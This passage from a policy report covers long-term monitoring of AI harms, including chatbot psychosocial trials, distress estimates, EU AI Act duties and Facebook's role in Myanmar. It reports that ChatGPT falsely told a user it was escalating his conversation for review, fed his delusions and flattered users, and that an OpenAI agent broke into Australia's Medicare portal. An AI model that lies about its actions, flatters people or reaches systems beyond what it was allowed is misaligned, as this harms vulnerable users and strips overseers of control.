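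The other paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* by Fang, Liu and colleagues, reported a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or a free choice of topic). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

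The first version of the paper reported that voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage faded with heavy use. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) note in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that the updated version found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any measured outcome. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but the researchers had not randomised how much people used it, and lonely people may have turned to it more.

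The lack of a significant effect does not show that the choice of voice or topic is harmless. With about 327 people in each of the three text and voice groups, a simple comparison of two groups would reliably detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, but could easily miss a smaller one. Adjusting for starting scores makes somewhat smaller differences detectable. The trial had no group that went without ChatGPT, so it could not measure the effect of using a chatbot at all. Four weeks is also a short time for someone's friendships to change.

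Later experiments have found effects by varying how the chatbot behaves. Li and colleagues describe a study in which three weeks of interaction with a flattering chatbot changed how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. They also cite research on AI companions that found momentary reductions in loneliness over a week of use. A companion that makes someone feel better tonight could still make the effort of seeing friends less appealing next month, so studies should measure both immediate and longer-term effects.

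### Estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimated the share of users who showed signs of serious distress in a given week. The right-hand column of the table applies these estimates to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had around that time.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
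|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures are based on signs in messages, not diagnoses, and OpenAI warned that small changes in method could alter them considerably. They do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some users were unwell before they used it, and it may have helped some users. To estimate harm, OpenAI would need to know how often similar people develop the same problems without using a chatbot. OpenAI's figures are also not directly comparable with Anthropic's, which count conversations instead of people.

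A trial of ordinary size cannot replace platform data. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a trial with 981 participants would include, on average, fewer than one such person per week. Researchers can find these cases in platform data, but they need to follow the people affected to learn whether they recover.

In October 2026, OpenAI released its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). A first report is useful mainly as a baseline. Later reports will show change only if OpenAI keeps the same definitions and the same method of estimating who is a teenager. For example, if it improves its age estimates, more teenagers will appear in the data even if no more of them are using ChatGPT.

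### From detecting distress to acting in time

Until recently, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for distress, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Khaleej Times' reprint of the same New York Times article. The company therefore did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

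Searching for distress creates a different problem, because someone has to handle what turns up. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that has to work through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. One former member felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

If software flagged only the 1.2 million users a week with possible suicidal plans, and each review took five minutes, reviewers would need roughly 100,000 hours a week, or about 2,500 full-time staff. But software also flags people by mistake. If it caught 90% of those users and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, reviewers would receive about nine million cases a week, and only 12% of them would be genuine. A provider can raise the threshold for flagging to reduce the number of cases, but the software will then miss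 more people who need help.

A correct flag helps only if someone acts on it. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. For nearly a month, ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in these transcripts, though it is unclear whether the company was running the tools on them at the time. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the problem to OpenAI, it falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for review.

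Acting on one account may not be enough. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a user's account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI closed the account, but the user opened another and kept talking to ChatGPT. Eight months after the flag, the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI says it did not know about the second account until after the shooting. Closing an account can stop a chatbot from helping someone for a while, but the provider also loses evidence of what that person does next.

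Another possible response is to alert someone who knows the user. OpenAI promised such alerts to parents when it announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published by the non-profit Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, but no alerts arrived. Some protections worked, such as refusing explicit sexual roleplay.

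OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). This objection is worth investigating because safeguards might respond differently to a new test account than to one with months of history. But parents also open new accounts and need to know whether alerts work from the first day. OpenAI could help settle the dispute by publishing how many alerts it sends, how long they take to arrive, and how many cases it later finds it missed.

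Speed alone would be a poor target because an unnecessary alert could expose a teenager to an angry parent or discourage them from asking for help again. So a provider also needs to find out what happened after each type of response, for example by asking a sample of users and parents a month later.

### Following people by age group

A change in how people use a chatbot may be harmless in one group but a warning sign in another. For example, *The Watchtower Imperative* says a sudden increase in session length could reflect healthy engagement in adults but growing dependence in adolescents. It proposes that an outside body monitor chatbots in use and compare each group with its own baseline. The table adapts the paper's list of what to measure at four stages of life.

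| Age | Main concern | What to follow |
|---|---|---|
| 13–17 | Dependence on a chatbot as a friend | How hard users find it to stop; time with AI compared with time with people |
| 18–25 | Relying on AI before learning to judge its answers | Whether users check uncertain answers; how well they perform without help |
| 26–64 | Acting on errors in important decisions | How often users challenge or overrule wrong answers |
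| 65 and over | Misplaced trust, fraud and loss of human contact | Whether trust matches accuracy; response to persuasive messages; contact with people |

The age groups are hypotheses to test. According to the paper, nobody has fully validated its stages or the traits behind them, and little is known about several groups, particularly young adults. More is known about how many teenagers use these systems. In a 2025 survey cited in the paper, 72% of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion.

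Comparing age groups in a single year can also mislead. If 16-year-olds depend on chatbots more than 40-year-olds do, the reason may be their age or that they grew up with the technology. Following the 16-year-olds until they are 25 would help, but the chatbots will have changed by then. Researchers cannot fully separate these explanations using dates alone, because a person's age always equals the current year minus their year of birth. Recruiting new 16-year-olds every few years and recording which version of the chatbot each person used can help separate them.

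Surveys also underestimate harm when the users who are harmed are more likely to drop out. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are seriously harmed, and half of them stop answering surveys, compared with 20% of the others. The researchers will then find harm in 50 of the remaining 770 people, or 6.5% instead of 10%. If users agree, researchers can reduce this error by also collecting their health records or asking a relative they have named.

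### What period the safety evidence covers

Li and colleagues propose that providers report, alongside their safety evidence, which answers and patterns of interaction they tested, with which people, in which configuration, and for how long they followed those people. The configuration includes the chatbot's instructions and whether it remembers earlier conversations. A company could then no longer present a good result on single answers as evidence that years of companionship are safe.

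Some of this evidence can come from tests that take only hours. An evaluator can simulate a user who repeatedly returns with the same suspicion and see whether the chatbot becomes more certain of it each time. They can also change the order of the user's disclosures or turn off the chatbot's memory. Li and colleagues stress that a simulated user can show how the chatbot behaves but cannot become lonely or dependent, so any claim about effects on people still requires research with people.

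The main objection to long studies is that they are expensive and could keep useful products off the market. Li and colleagues answer that the evidence required should depend on the role a product offers. A tool for one isolated task would need far less evidence than a permanent personal adviser, and providers could test reversible safeguards while longer studies continue. They ask for clear limits on what providers claim and do not require certainty before release.

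This answer is reasonable for a product sold as a companion but works less well for a general-purpose assistant, which people may buy to write code and then use to discuss their marriage. A provider could avoid the heavier requirements by advertising only coding. Basing the requirements on usage data could prevent this. If a system like Clio found that a substantial share of conversations concerned personal relationships, the provider would have to produce evidence for that use, however it advertised the product.

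Providers replace models within months, so a two-year study may end with results about a chatbot that no longer exists. The findings would still be useful if they concerned a feature that later versions share, such as memory or a tendency to agree with users. Researchers can study such a feature by varying it randomly and keeping the rest of the chatbot the same.

### Privacy and access for outside researchers

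Following people over time requires linking their conversations, and Clio's design hides those links from analysts. Li and colleagues warn that watching for gradual harm must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance. If a provider builds a psychological profile of every user to protect them from manipulation, it could also use those profiles to manipulate them.

Removing names gives only partial protection. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) reports that contractors on a project called Lily read real conversations without usernames, but that they can learn more about a user from summaries drawn from ChatGPT's memory. Opting out of data sharing does not remove earlier chats that were already eligible for review. Clio sets a stricter standard for what its analysts see. It treats any information that could identify a small group, such as a village of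 100 people or a business with 15 staff, as private.

If only the provider sees the data, however, the public has to trust the provider to ask the right questions and publish the answers. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition gives companies a reason to withhold usage data even when releasing it would serve the public. Public collections of conversations are a poor substitute. They examined two, and neither resembled ordinary use of Claude, because one contained many requests for image prompts and the other contained many attempts to test a model's limits.

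Outsiders can learn a good deal without receiving everyone's conversations. They could submit questions for the provider to run through a system like Clio, with an independent auditor checking the method and results. This could show how common a pattern is, but not what happened to individual users afterward.

To track outcomes, researchers could recruit users who agree to share their conversations and answer regular surveys. Brooks gave Adler permission to study his transcripts, and a standing group of several thousand volunteers would make such research more systematic. As with job applicants' linked results, an independent organisation should hold the records, and each person should be able to withdraw. Conversations also mention friends and relatives who haven't consented, so the organisation would need to remove their details before researchers see the text.

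Volunteers will differ from other users, and someone who believes a chatbot has chosen them for a secret mission is unlikely to join a study of it. The provider can measure part of this difference by comparing aggregate figures for volunteers and all users, such as age, hours of use and the share of conversations with signs of distress. If signs of distress are half as common among volunteers as among all users, researchers can give distressed volunteers more weight, but they still have to assume that these volunteers resemble the distressed users who did not join.

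## Reassessing human-rights impacts, and what the law requires

A performance test measures how often a system is wrong. A human-rights assessor starts from the rights of the people affected and works out how the system, and the organisation using it, could interfere with those rights. Suppose a welfare office stops a family's payments by mistake. A performance test would count one error, but an assessor also needs to know whether the office warned the family, how they could object, what they lived on in the meantime, and whether they got the money back.

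A system can pass an accuracy test but fail a human-rights assessment, or the reverse. A welfare office's system may be very accurate because it uses medical records that the office had no right to collect. Another system may make many errors but do little damage because staff correct them before anyone loses money. Averages also count for less in a human-rights assessment, since a right belongs to each person and a lower error rate does not help a family that has lost its home. But most rights allow some interference. A welfare office may check claims if the checks are lawful and proportionate, so an assessor has to distinguish a risk to a right from a proven violation, as Marciniak does when studying the power of large technology companies.

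### Judging how severe a harm is

Most methods build on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) explain in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* that the principles direct companies to consider three factors: scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it may reach) and remediability (whether anyone can put it right). Like many practitioners, they add a fourth factor, likelihood.

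| Harm at the welfare office | Scale | Scope | Remediability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decision letter arrives two days late | Minor | 4,000 households a year | Easy to put right |
| A wrongful stop leads to eviction | Grave | 3 households a year | Rarely possible once the home has a new tenant |

Under the Guiding Principles, a company that cannot address every harm at once should begin with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible. The evictions therefore come before the late letters, even though an analyst who gave each letter one point and each eviction 500 would rank the letters first, by 4,000 points to 1,500. Likelihood still matters, because a harm that might occur once in a thousand years would hardly justify closing a useful service. The principles contain no formula for weighing severity against likelihood, and two careful assessors could reach different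 conclusions.

*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded researchers that rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, with no numerical scores and no averaging across rights. Averaging can hide a serious effect on one right. If a system scored 1 out of 4 for its effects on privacy, equality and access to information, but 4 for social security, the average would be 1.75, which looks harmless. The method comes from an expert's advice to researchers, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), and is not official EU guidance.

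Raman and colleagues turn some of these factors into measurements of a model, using the rate of bad outputs for likelihood, a severity score for scale, and differences between groups for scope. They leave out remediability because it depends on the organisation that uses the model. For example, a newsroom with careful editors can correct a false sentence that another newsroom would print.

The case study compared five language models writing about Donald Trump's false claim that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. It counted three ways an article could damage readers' access to information: repeating the claim as if it were true, leaving it out or playing it down, and denying it without evidence. A model that avoided the subject would do well on a test for false statements, but not on this one.

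### Turning a right into indicators

The right to social security is too broad to measure directly. *Human Rights Indicators* (2012), a guide from the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, measures a right with three types of indicator. Structural indicators cover commitments in law and policy, process indicators cover what the authorities do to keep them, and outcome indicators cover what people experience. Here are invented figures for the welfare office, which now stops payments when it flags a household.

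| Type | Indicator | Before the system | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Every recipient has a legal right of appeal | Yes | Yes |
| Process | Average days from a stop to a human review | 10 | 40 |
| Outcome | Wrongful stops per 1,000 recent arrivals | 4 | 6 |
| Outcome | Wrongful stops per 1,000 other recipients | 4 | 4 |

If a household receives nothing until the review, multiplying the number of stops by the waiting time gives an estimate of the days without money. For every 1,000 recent arrivals, the total rises from 40 days (4 × 10) to 240 (6 × 40), and for every 1,000 other recipients, it rises from 40 days to 160 (4 × 40). A test of error rates would show no change in the second group, even though its members now spend four times as long without benefits they are owed.

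Each type of indicator can mislead when used alone. The legal right of appeal is the same in both columns, but it now protects people much less. An office can shorten the wait by having reviewers approve a file every minute, so it should also record how often a review changes the decision. Successful appeals undercount wrongful stops, so independent staff should also re-examine a random sample of stopped cases.

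The indicators also do not identify the cause. Staff cuts could explain the longer wait, in which case retraining the model would not help.

### Events that should reopen an assessment

An assessment describes one system, used in one way on certain people. When any of these changes, the old conclusions may no longer hold. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H*, part of a non-binding US framework for AI in criminal justice, calls for reassessing systems with substantial risk every year, and immediately after certain events. The table applies this approach to the welfare office and adds complaints and volume as triggers.

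| Event | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New population | The office begins to screen students | Whether the training data and baseline include them |
| New use | The tax office starts using the scores | The legal basis, and what a wrong score now costs people |
| Model update | The provider changes how the system weighs income | Errors by group, compared with the version last assessed |
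| Complaint pattern | Many people with the same disability miss the appeal deadline | Whether notices and appeal routes work for them |
| Change of law | Parliament cuts the time to appeal from 60 days to 14 | Whether people can still undo a wrong decision |
| Growth in volume | The office screens ten times as many applications | The number of people harmed, and whether reviewers can keep up |

The change of law in this example does not affect the software, so no technical monitor would detect it. The growth in volume could also go unnoticed, because the error rate may stay the same. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, a training text from Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection, points out that an error level acceptable at a thousand outputs a day may be unacceptable at a million. An error rate of 1% would mean ten errors a day at the lower volume and 10,000 at the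 higher.

A full assessment after every small update would be impractical. The Council on Criminal Justice limits the requirement to updates that alter a system's core functions, learning processes or decision logic, but it treats an AI feature added to an ordinary product as a new deployment. Small updates can still add up, so the table compares each version with the last one assessed, not just the previous one.

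Fixed review dates are also necessary because a gradual harm may not set off any of these triggers, and a deployer cannot respond to an update that the provider never announced.

### HUDERIA and the EU's fundamental rights assessment

In November 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Users first analyse the setting where the system will operate, then consult the people it may affect, assess the risks and plan how to reduce them. They return to these steps throughout the system's life.

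The EU's AI Act makes the fundamental rights impact assessment a legal duty. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, traces it to earlier human-rights impact assessments, which the Act combines with the approach of product-safety law.

| | HUDERIA | EU assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary guidance | Binding on certain deployers |
| Who carries it out | Public bodies and companies | Mainly public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance |
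| How to judge severity | Scale, scope, reversibility and likelihood | The Act sets no detailed method |
| Role of affected people | A separate part of the method | Suggested in the Act's introductory text |
| Later reviews | Repeated throughout the system's life | An update when the deployer considers that something has changed |

*Article 27*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires a deployer to complete the assessment before putting the system into use. The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, who may be affected, the specific risks to them, how staff will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs. The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

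The duty has large gaps. A private company that uses AI to choose whom to hire generally does not have to carry out this assessment, although a rejection can affect someone's livelihood as much as a refused loan. *Article 27* also applies only to the first use. The deployer must update the information if it considers any of it out of date, but it does not have to check by any fixed date.

HUDERIA is better suited to long-term monitoring than the duty in the EU AI Act because its users revisit the risks even when nothing obvious has changed. But a deployer can ignore HUDERIA without penalty. An organisation subject to the EU duty could follow HUDERIA's steps where the Act doesn't specify what to do.

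### Whether assessments become paperwork

Critics fear that deployers will fill in a form, file it and change nothing. One such form, DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, runs to 64 pages, though it also covers the assessment that data-protection law requires. The deployer assesses its own system, and under Article 27 it must notify the authority but does not need to wait for approval.

Lack of knowledge adds to the problem. *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) reports that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed developers, sellers and users of AI in areas including social benefits. FRA's *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025) concluded that many of them do not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. Interviews cannot show how common this is across Europe, but people who cannot recognise a risk will probably copy standard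 phrases into a form.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, simplifies the impact assessment by letting a deployer refer to or reuse relevant parts of its data-protection assessment. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, must also produce a questionnaire, including through an automated tool. Although this could encourage box-ticking, a small town with two IT staff is more likely to complete a short questionnaire properly than a 64-page form, and even a brief record gives a later investigator something to compare with what happened.

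Whether events could prove the assessment wrong matters more than its length. "Human oversight will reduce the risk of error" is hard to disprove. The office could instead write that reviews will take no more than 14 days, that wrongful stops will stay below five per 1,000 in every group, and that it will switch off automatic stops if either figure exceeds its limit for two months. Under that commitment, the figures above would have required the office to switch them off.

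Two other proposals address how to carry out the assessment. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights mainly for public authorities, divides the work into five phases. CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* describes the guide's aim as meaningful governance in place of formal compliance. *Proposing PaFRIA*, by Ullstein, Hohendanner and colleagues, proposes a process that involves affected people. Recipients may know, for example, that the appeal form works badly on a phone, which an official at a desk could easily miss. But consultation can also become a formality unless the office has to explain which suggestions it rejected and why.

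### Who must do what under the AI Act

The Act's monitoring duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in welfare, hiring, education and credit. The main duties are in four articles.

| Article | Who | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them |
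| 27 | Certain deployers | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use and update the assessment |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime, following a written plan |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities and investigate them |

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to stop using a system if they have reason to think that it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, even when they follow the instructions. They must inform the provider and the authority without undue delay. They must also keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for monitoring that relies on loan defaults or welfare appeals, which can take a year.

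*Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires providers to monitor how their systems interact with other AI systems, where relevant. But the purpose of this monitoring is to check that the system still meets the Act's technical requirements, so a provider could comply without learning that families had fallen behind on their rent.

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. The European Commission's *Article 73* allows at most 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

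Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths and serious damage to health, property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Discrimination against thousands of applicants could therefore qualify. But the reporting deadline starts when someone becomes aware of an incident, and for a harm spread thinly across many people, there may be no such moment. Even after a statistical test detects a difference between groups, the company may spend months deciding whether that difference breaks the law.

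### Dates and missing guidance

The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed Articles 26 and 27, along with most other high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as welfare and hiring. For AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

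The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so it is unclear how much providers have to monitor and report before December 2027.

Systems already in use get more time. If the welfare office's system went into service before December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, the provider and the office have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A private lender's system from the same period has no deadline and can stay outside these rules until its design changes significantly. This exemption gives the lender a reason not to improve the system, and it applies even if drift makes the unchanged system more harmful.

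Much of the promised guidance is unfinished. The questionnaire for deployers is still a draft, on which the European Commission asked for comments in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The Omnibus also dropped the plan for a compulsory, uniform template for providers' monitoring plans. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first postponed duties begin, to publish guidance with a voluntary template.

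The guidance on serious incidents was due by 2 August 2025. The Commission issued a draft that September (*AI Act*, 2025), and Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance*). The Commission does not appear to have published a final version.

In the meantime, data-protection law requires deployers to manage risks to people's rights for as long as they process personal data. *Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection* adds that complying with the AI Act will often be necessary for data protection but rarely enough.

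### The United States and Canada

The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) sets rules for federal agencies but does not bind private companies. An agency must test an AI system and assess its impact before using it in decisions with serious consequences for people. It must then monitor the system for harm and, where appropriate, give the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and a senior official can waive requirements for a particular use.

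Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also covers federal departments. A department answers a questionnaire that places its system on one of four levels, from brief and reversible effects to permanent ones. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as a final decision by a person. The department must publish the results and review them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The levels, like the Guiding Principles, emphasize whether a harm can be undone, and the published results give outsiders a dated document to check. But like the US rules, the directive would not apply to a bank or a private employer.

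### Who holds the data and who sees the harm

A provider can see how its system behaves for every customer but may never meet the people it affects. Deployers see effects such as missed rent and angry phone calls but often cannot inspect the model, and each party can assume that the other is monitoring. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner who helps deployers prepare for the Act reports that many regard the work as "the vendor's job". This is one adviser's experience, not a survey, but the contractual position makes it plausible.

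Providers and deployers also have reasons not to look closely for harm. A provider that finds it may face fines, lawsuits and lost customers. A deployer may have to suspend a system it has already paid for, even though its remaining staff can no longer do the work by hand. Finding harm early can be cheaper than a scandal, but the savings are uncertain and the costs are immediate. Contracts can change these incentives. The Council on Criminal Justice advises buyers to negotiate access to data and responsibility for monitoring before they sign, while they still have some bargaining power.

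When a harm is discovered, the evidence may be spread across several companies. Marciniak notes that people find it harder to contest a decision when different contractors hold the data, the model's documentation and the technical expertise. An employer may be legally responsible for a decision it cannot fully explain.

Under the Omnibus, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can request documents created under the AI Act from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. This power covers only existing documents. If nobody counted wrongful stops by group, an equality authority has no figures to request, though it can still use any powers it has under other laws. Journalists, researchers and the people affected do not have this right.

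The Omnibus allows deployers to use data on ethnicity or health to detect and correct bias when no other data will do, and specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. This could make audits of feedback loops much more accurate, but the Omnibus does not require anyone to run them. The deployer must not give other parties access to the data, and must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. An outside auditor may therefore have to rely on published counts. The office should keep those counts, without personal details, so that it can tell years later whether the bias has returned.

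Responsibility is also divided among the authorities. The AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, while national authorities supervise other organisations that use these systems. If a high-risk system of this kind causes a serious incident, its provider reports to the AI Office. The Office must then pass the information to the country where the provider or its representative is based, even if people were harmed in a different country.

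### Late notice in the Medicare case

Authorities affected by an AI incident can go months without learning of it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model acting largely on its own, broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

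During those months, the government could not check for itself what the agent had reached, warn anyone affected or look for similar attempts on other portals. The logs could also have expired. Even if the harm turns out to be small, the people responsible for the portal need to establish that themselves.

The EU's 15-day limit might not have applied to a similar case in Europe. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, and a general-purpose agent may not be one. The provider would also have to classify the event as a serious incident, which is harder to do when the known effects are minor. A better rule for such cases would require providers to report any unauthorised access to a public system within days, before anyone has determined how much harm it did.

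In November 2026, the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). To judge whether companies are disclosing incidents faster, regulators would need to know when each incident happened, when the company discovered it, when the company told the affected organisation, and when the public found out.

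## Monitoring AI in conflict, displacement and aid

Late discovery of a harm is worse for people caught in a war or living in a refugee camp, because they can seldom appeal, sue or switch provider, and they may lose food or safety as a result. Monitoring methods designed for banks and welfare offices also work less well in these settings.

### Four obstacles to ordinary monitoring

People in a crisis often cannot freely refuse to give their data. *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* (Vinck and Pham, 2026) points out that registration or access to services may depend on it. Consent rates are therefore nearly useless as a sign of approval. If 99% of families agree to an iris scan required to collect food, the agency learns only that they need food. It would learn more by letting families collect the same food with a paper card instead and counting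 how many choose the card.

Records can also endanger the people in them. Monitors want names, places and ethnicity so they can trace harms and compare groups, but an armed group could use the same records to find its victims. Vinck and Pham warn that common safeguards protect less than people assume. Removing names has known weaknesses, and encryption secures data only in storage and in transit, because an AI model has to work on readable data. An agency may therefore have to delete logs that a bank would keep for years, losing evidence of harms that develop slowly.

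Populations also move, which makes baselines and follow-up surveys unreliable. As with chatbot users who stop answering surveys, the people harmed may be the most likely to drop out. A family wrongly refused cash aid has good reason to leave the camp and seek help elsewhere, so a later survey of those who remain will understate the harm.

Finally, the agency often does not control the model. It may be unable to inspect updates, as well as the undisclosed training data that Haas criticised. It may also not know which tools its staff use, in which case it cannot record their versions or rerun test cases on them. *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026), by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy and Data Friendly Space, reports that AI use in the sector is driven largely by individuals taking up commercial tools.

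These obstacles matter most for the needs that AI handles worst. In Vinck and Pham's ongoing evaluation, language models identify plainly stated needs, such as food or shelter, reasonably well. They do less well with discrimination, threats and physical safety, which people often describe indirectly because of fear or stigma. An overall accuracy score can hide this weakness.

Some evidence from practice also supports Haas's warning that poorly recorded places can look less urgent. Utkar (2026), in *What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice*, reports that crisis-forecasting tools sometimes gave places with incomplete data lower risk scores than conditions on the ground suggested. Utkar gives no figures, but writes for Omdena, a company that builds these tools, and so has little reason to invent a fault in them.

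### Facebook's ranking system in Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. For years beforehand, military-linked accounts and Buddhist nationalists had spread hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook. Facebook used machine learning to decide which posts each user saw. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) argues that this system amplified the hatred by favouring posts that provoked reactions, because such posts kept people on the site and helped sell more advertising.

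Much of the evidence existed before the violence, but few people could see all of it.

| When | What was visible | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| From 2012 | Internal studies indicating that the algorithms could cause serious harm | The company |
| 2012–2017 | Repeated warnings, including of a possible genocide | Activists and the company |
| July 2014 | Deadly riots in Mandalay after a false rape accusation spread on Facebook | Everyone; the authorities temporarily blocked the site |
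| 2016 | Internal research stating that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism | The company |
| 2018 | UN findings and an assessment that the company commissioned | The public |
| October 2021 | Leaked internal documents | The US Congress |

In mid-2014, Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar. It also backed a campaign that gave users "flower speech" stickers to post on hateful messages in protest. An activist involved in the campaign told Amnesty that the algorithms treated the stickers as a sign of enjoyment, so the messages reached more people. Engagement was a poor measure of approval, and a monitor who tracked only the number of stickers would have judged the campaign a success.

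The United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar concluded in 2018 that social media had played a significant role and that Facebook's response had been slow and ineffective. It regretted that the company could not provide country-level data on the spread of hate speech. Without this data, outsiders could not tell whether hate speech was growing or whether moderation was reducing it.

The mission was more careful about causation. Its chair had earlier said social media had played a "determining role", Time reported, but the mission's later report called for an independent investigation of the extent to which posts had led to violence.

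Facebook commissioned the non-profit consultancy BSR to assess its impact on human rights in Myanmar, and published the result in 2018. BSR praised Facebook in *Our human rights impact assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* for publishing the assessment unredacted. Facebook admitted that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. But the assessment was made a year after the killings, so it could only guide later action.

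Amnesty goes further than the UN mission and concludes that the company "substantially contributed" to the abuses. The leaked documents are strong evidence that the company knew about the general risk. But the documents Amnesty quotes on ranking describe the platform as a whole and do not measure how many more people in Myanmar saw a hateful post because of ranking. The company, now called Meta, told Amnesty that it had made significant investments in Myanmar since 2017, but declined to discuss the earlier period because of lawsuits.

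Outsiders have since shown that they can monitor hate speech without access to the ranking system. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) analysed material that 43 pages posted between July and December 2017 to establish the military's part in spreading hatred. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* followed current posts on three platforms and identified 612 that international law allows or requires authorities to restrict. For the 232 on Facebook, the group waited to see whether the company would remove them unprompted, then tested its reporting and appeal systems, and found that such speech persists. This method can reveal a failure of moderation within weeks, but it cannot show which users the algorithm sent each post to.

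### The register of Rohingya refugees

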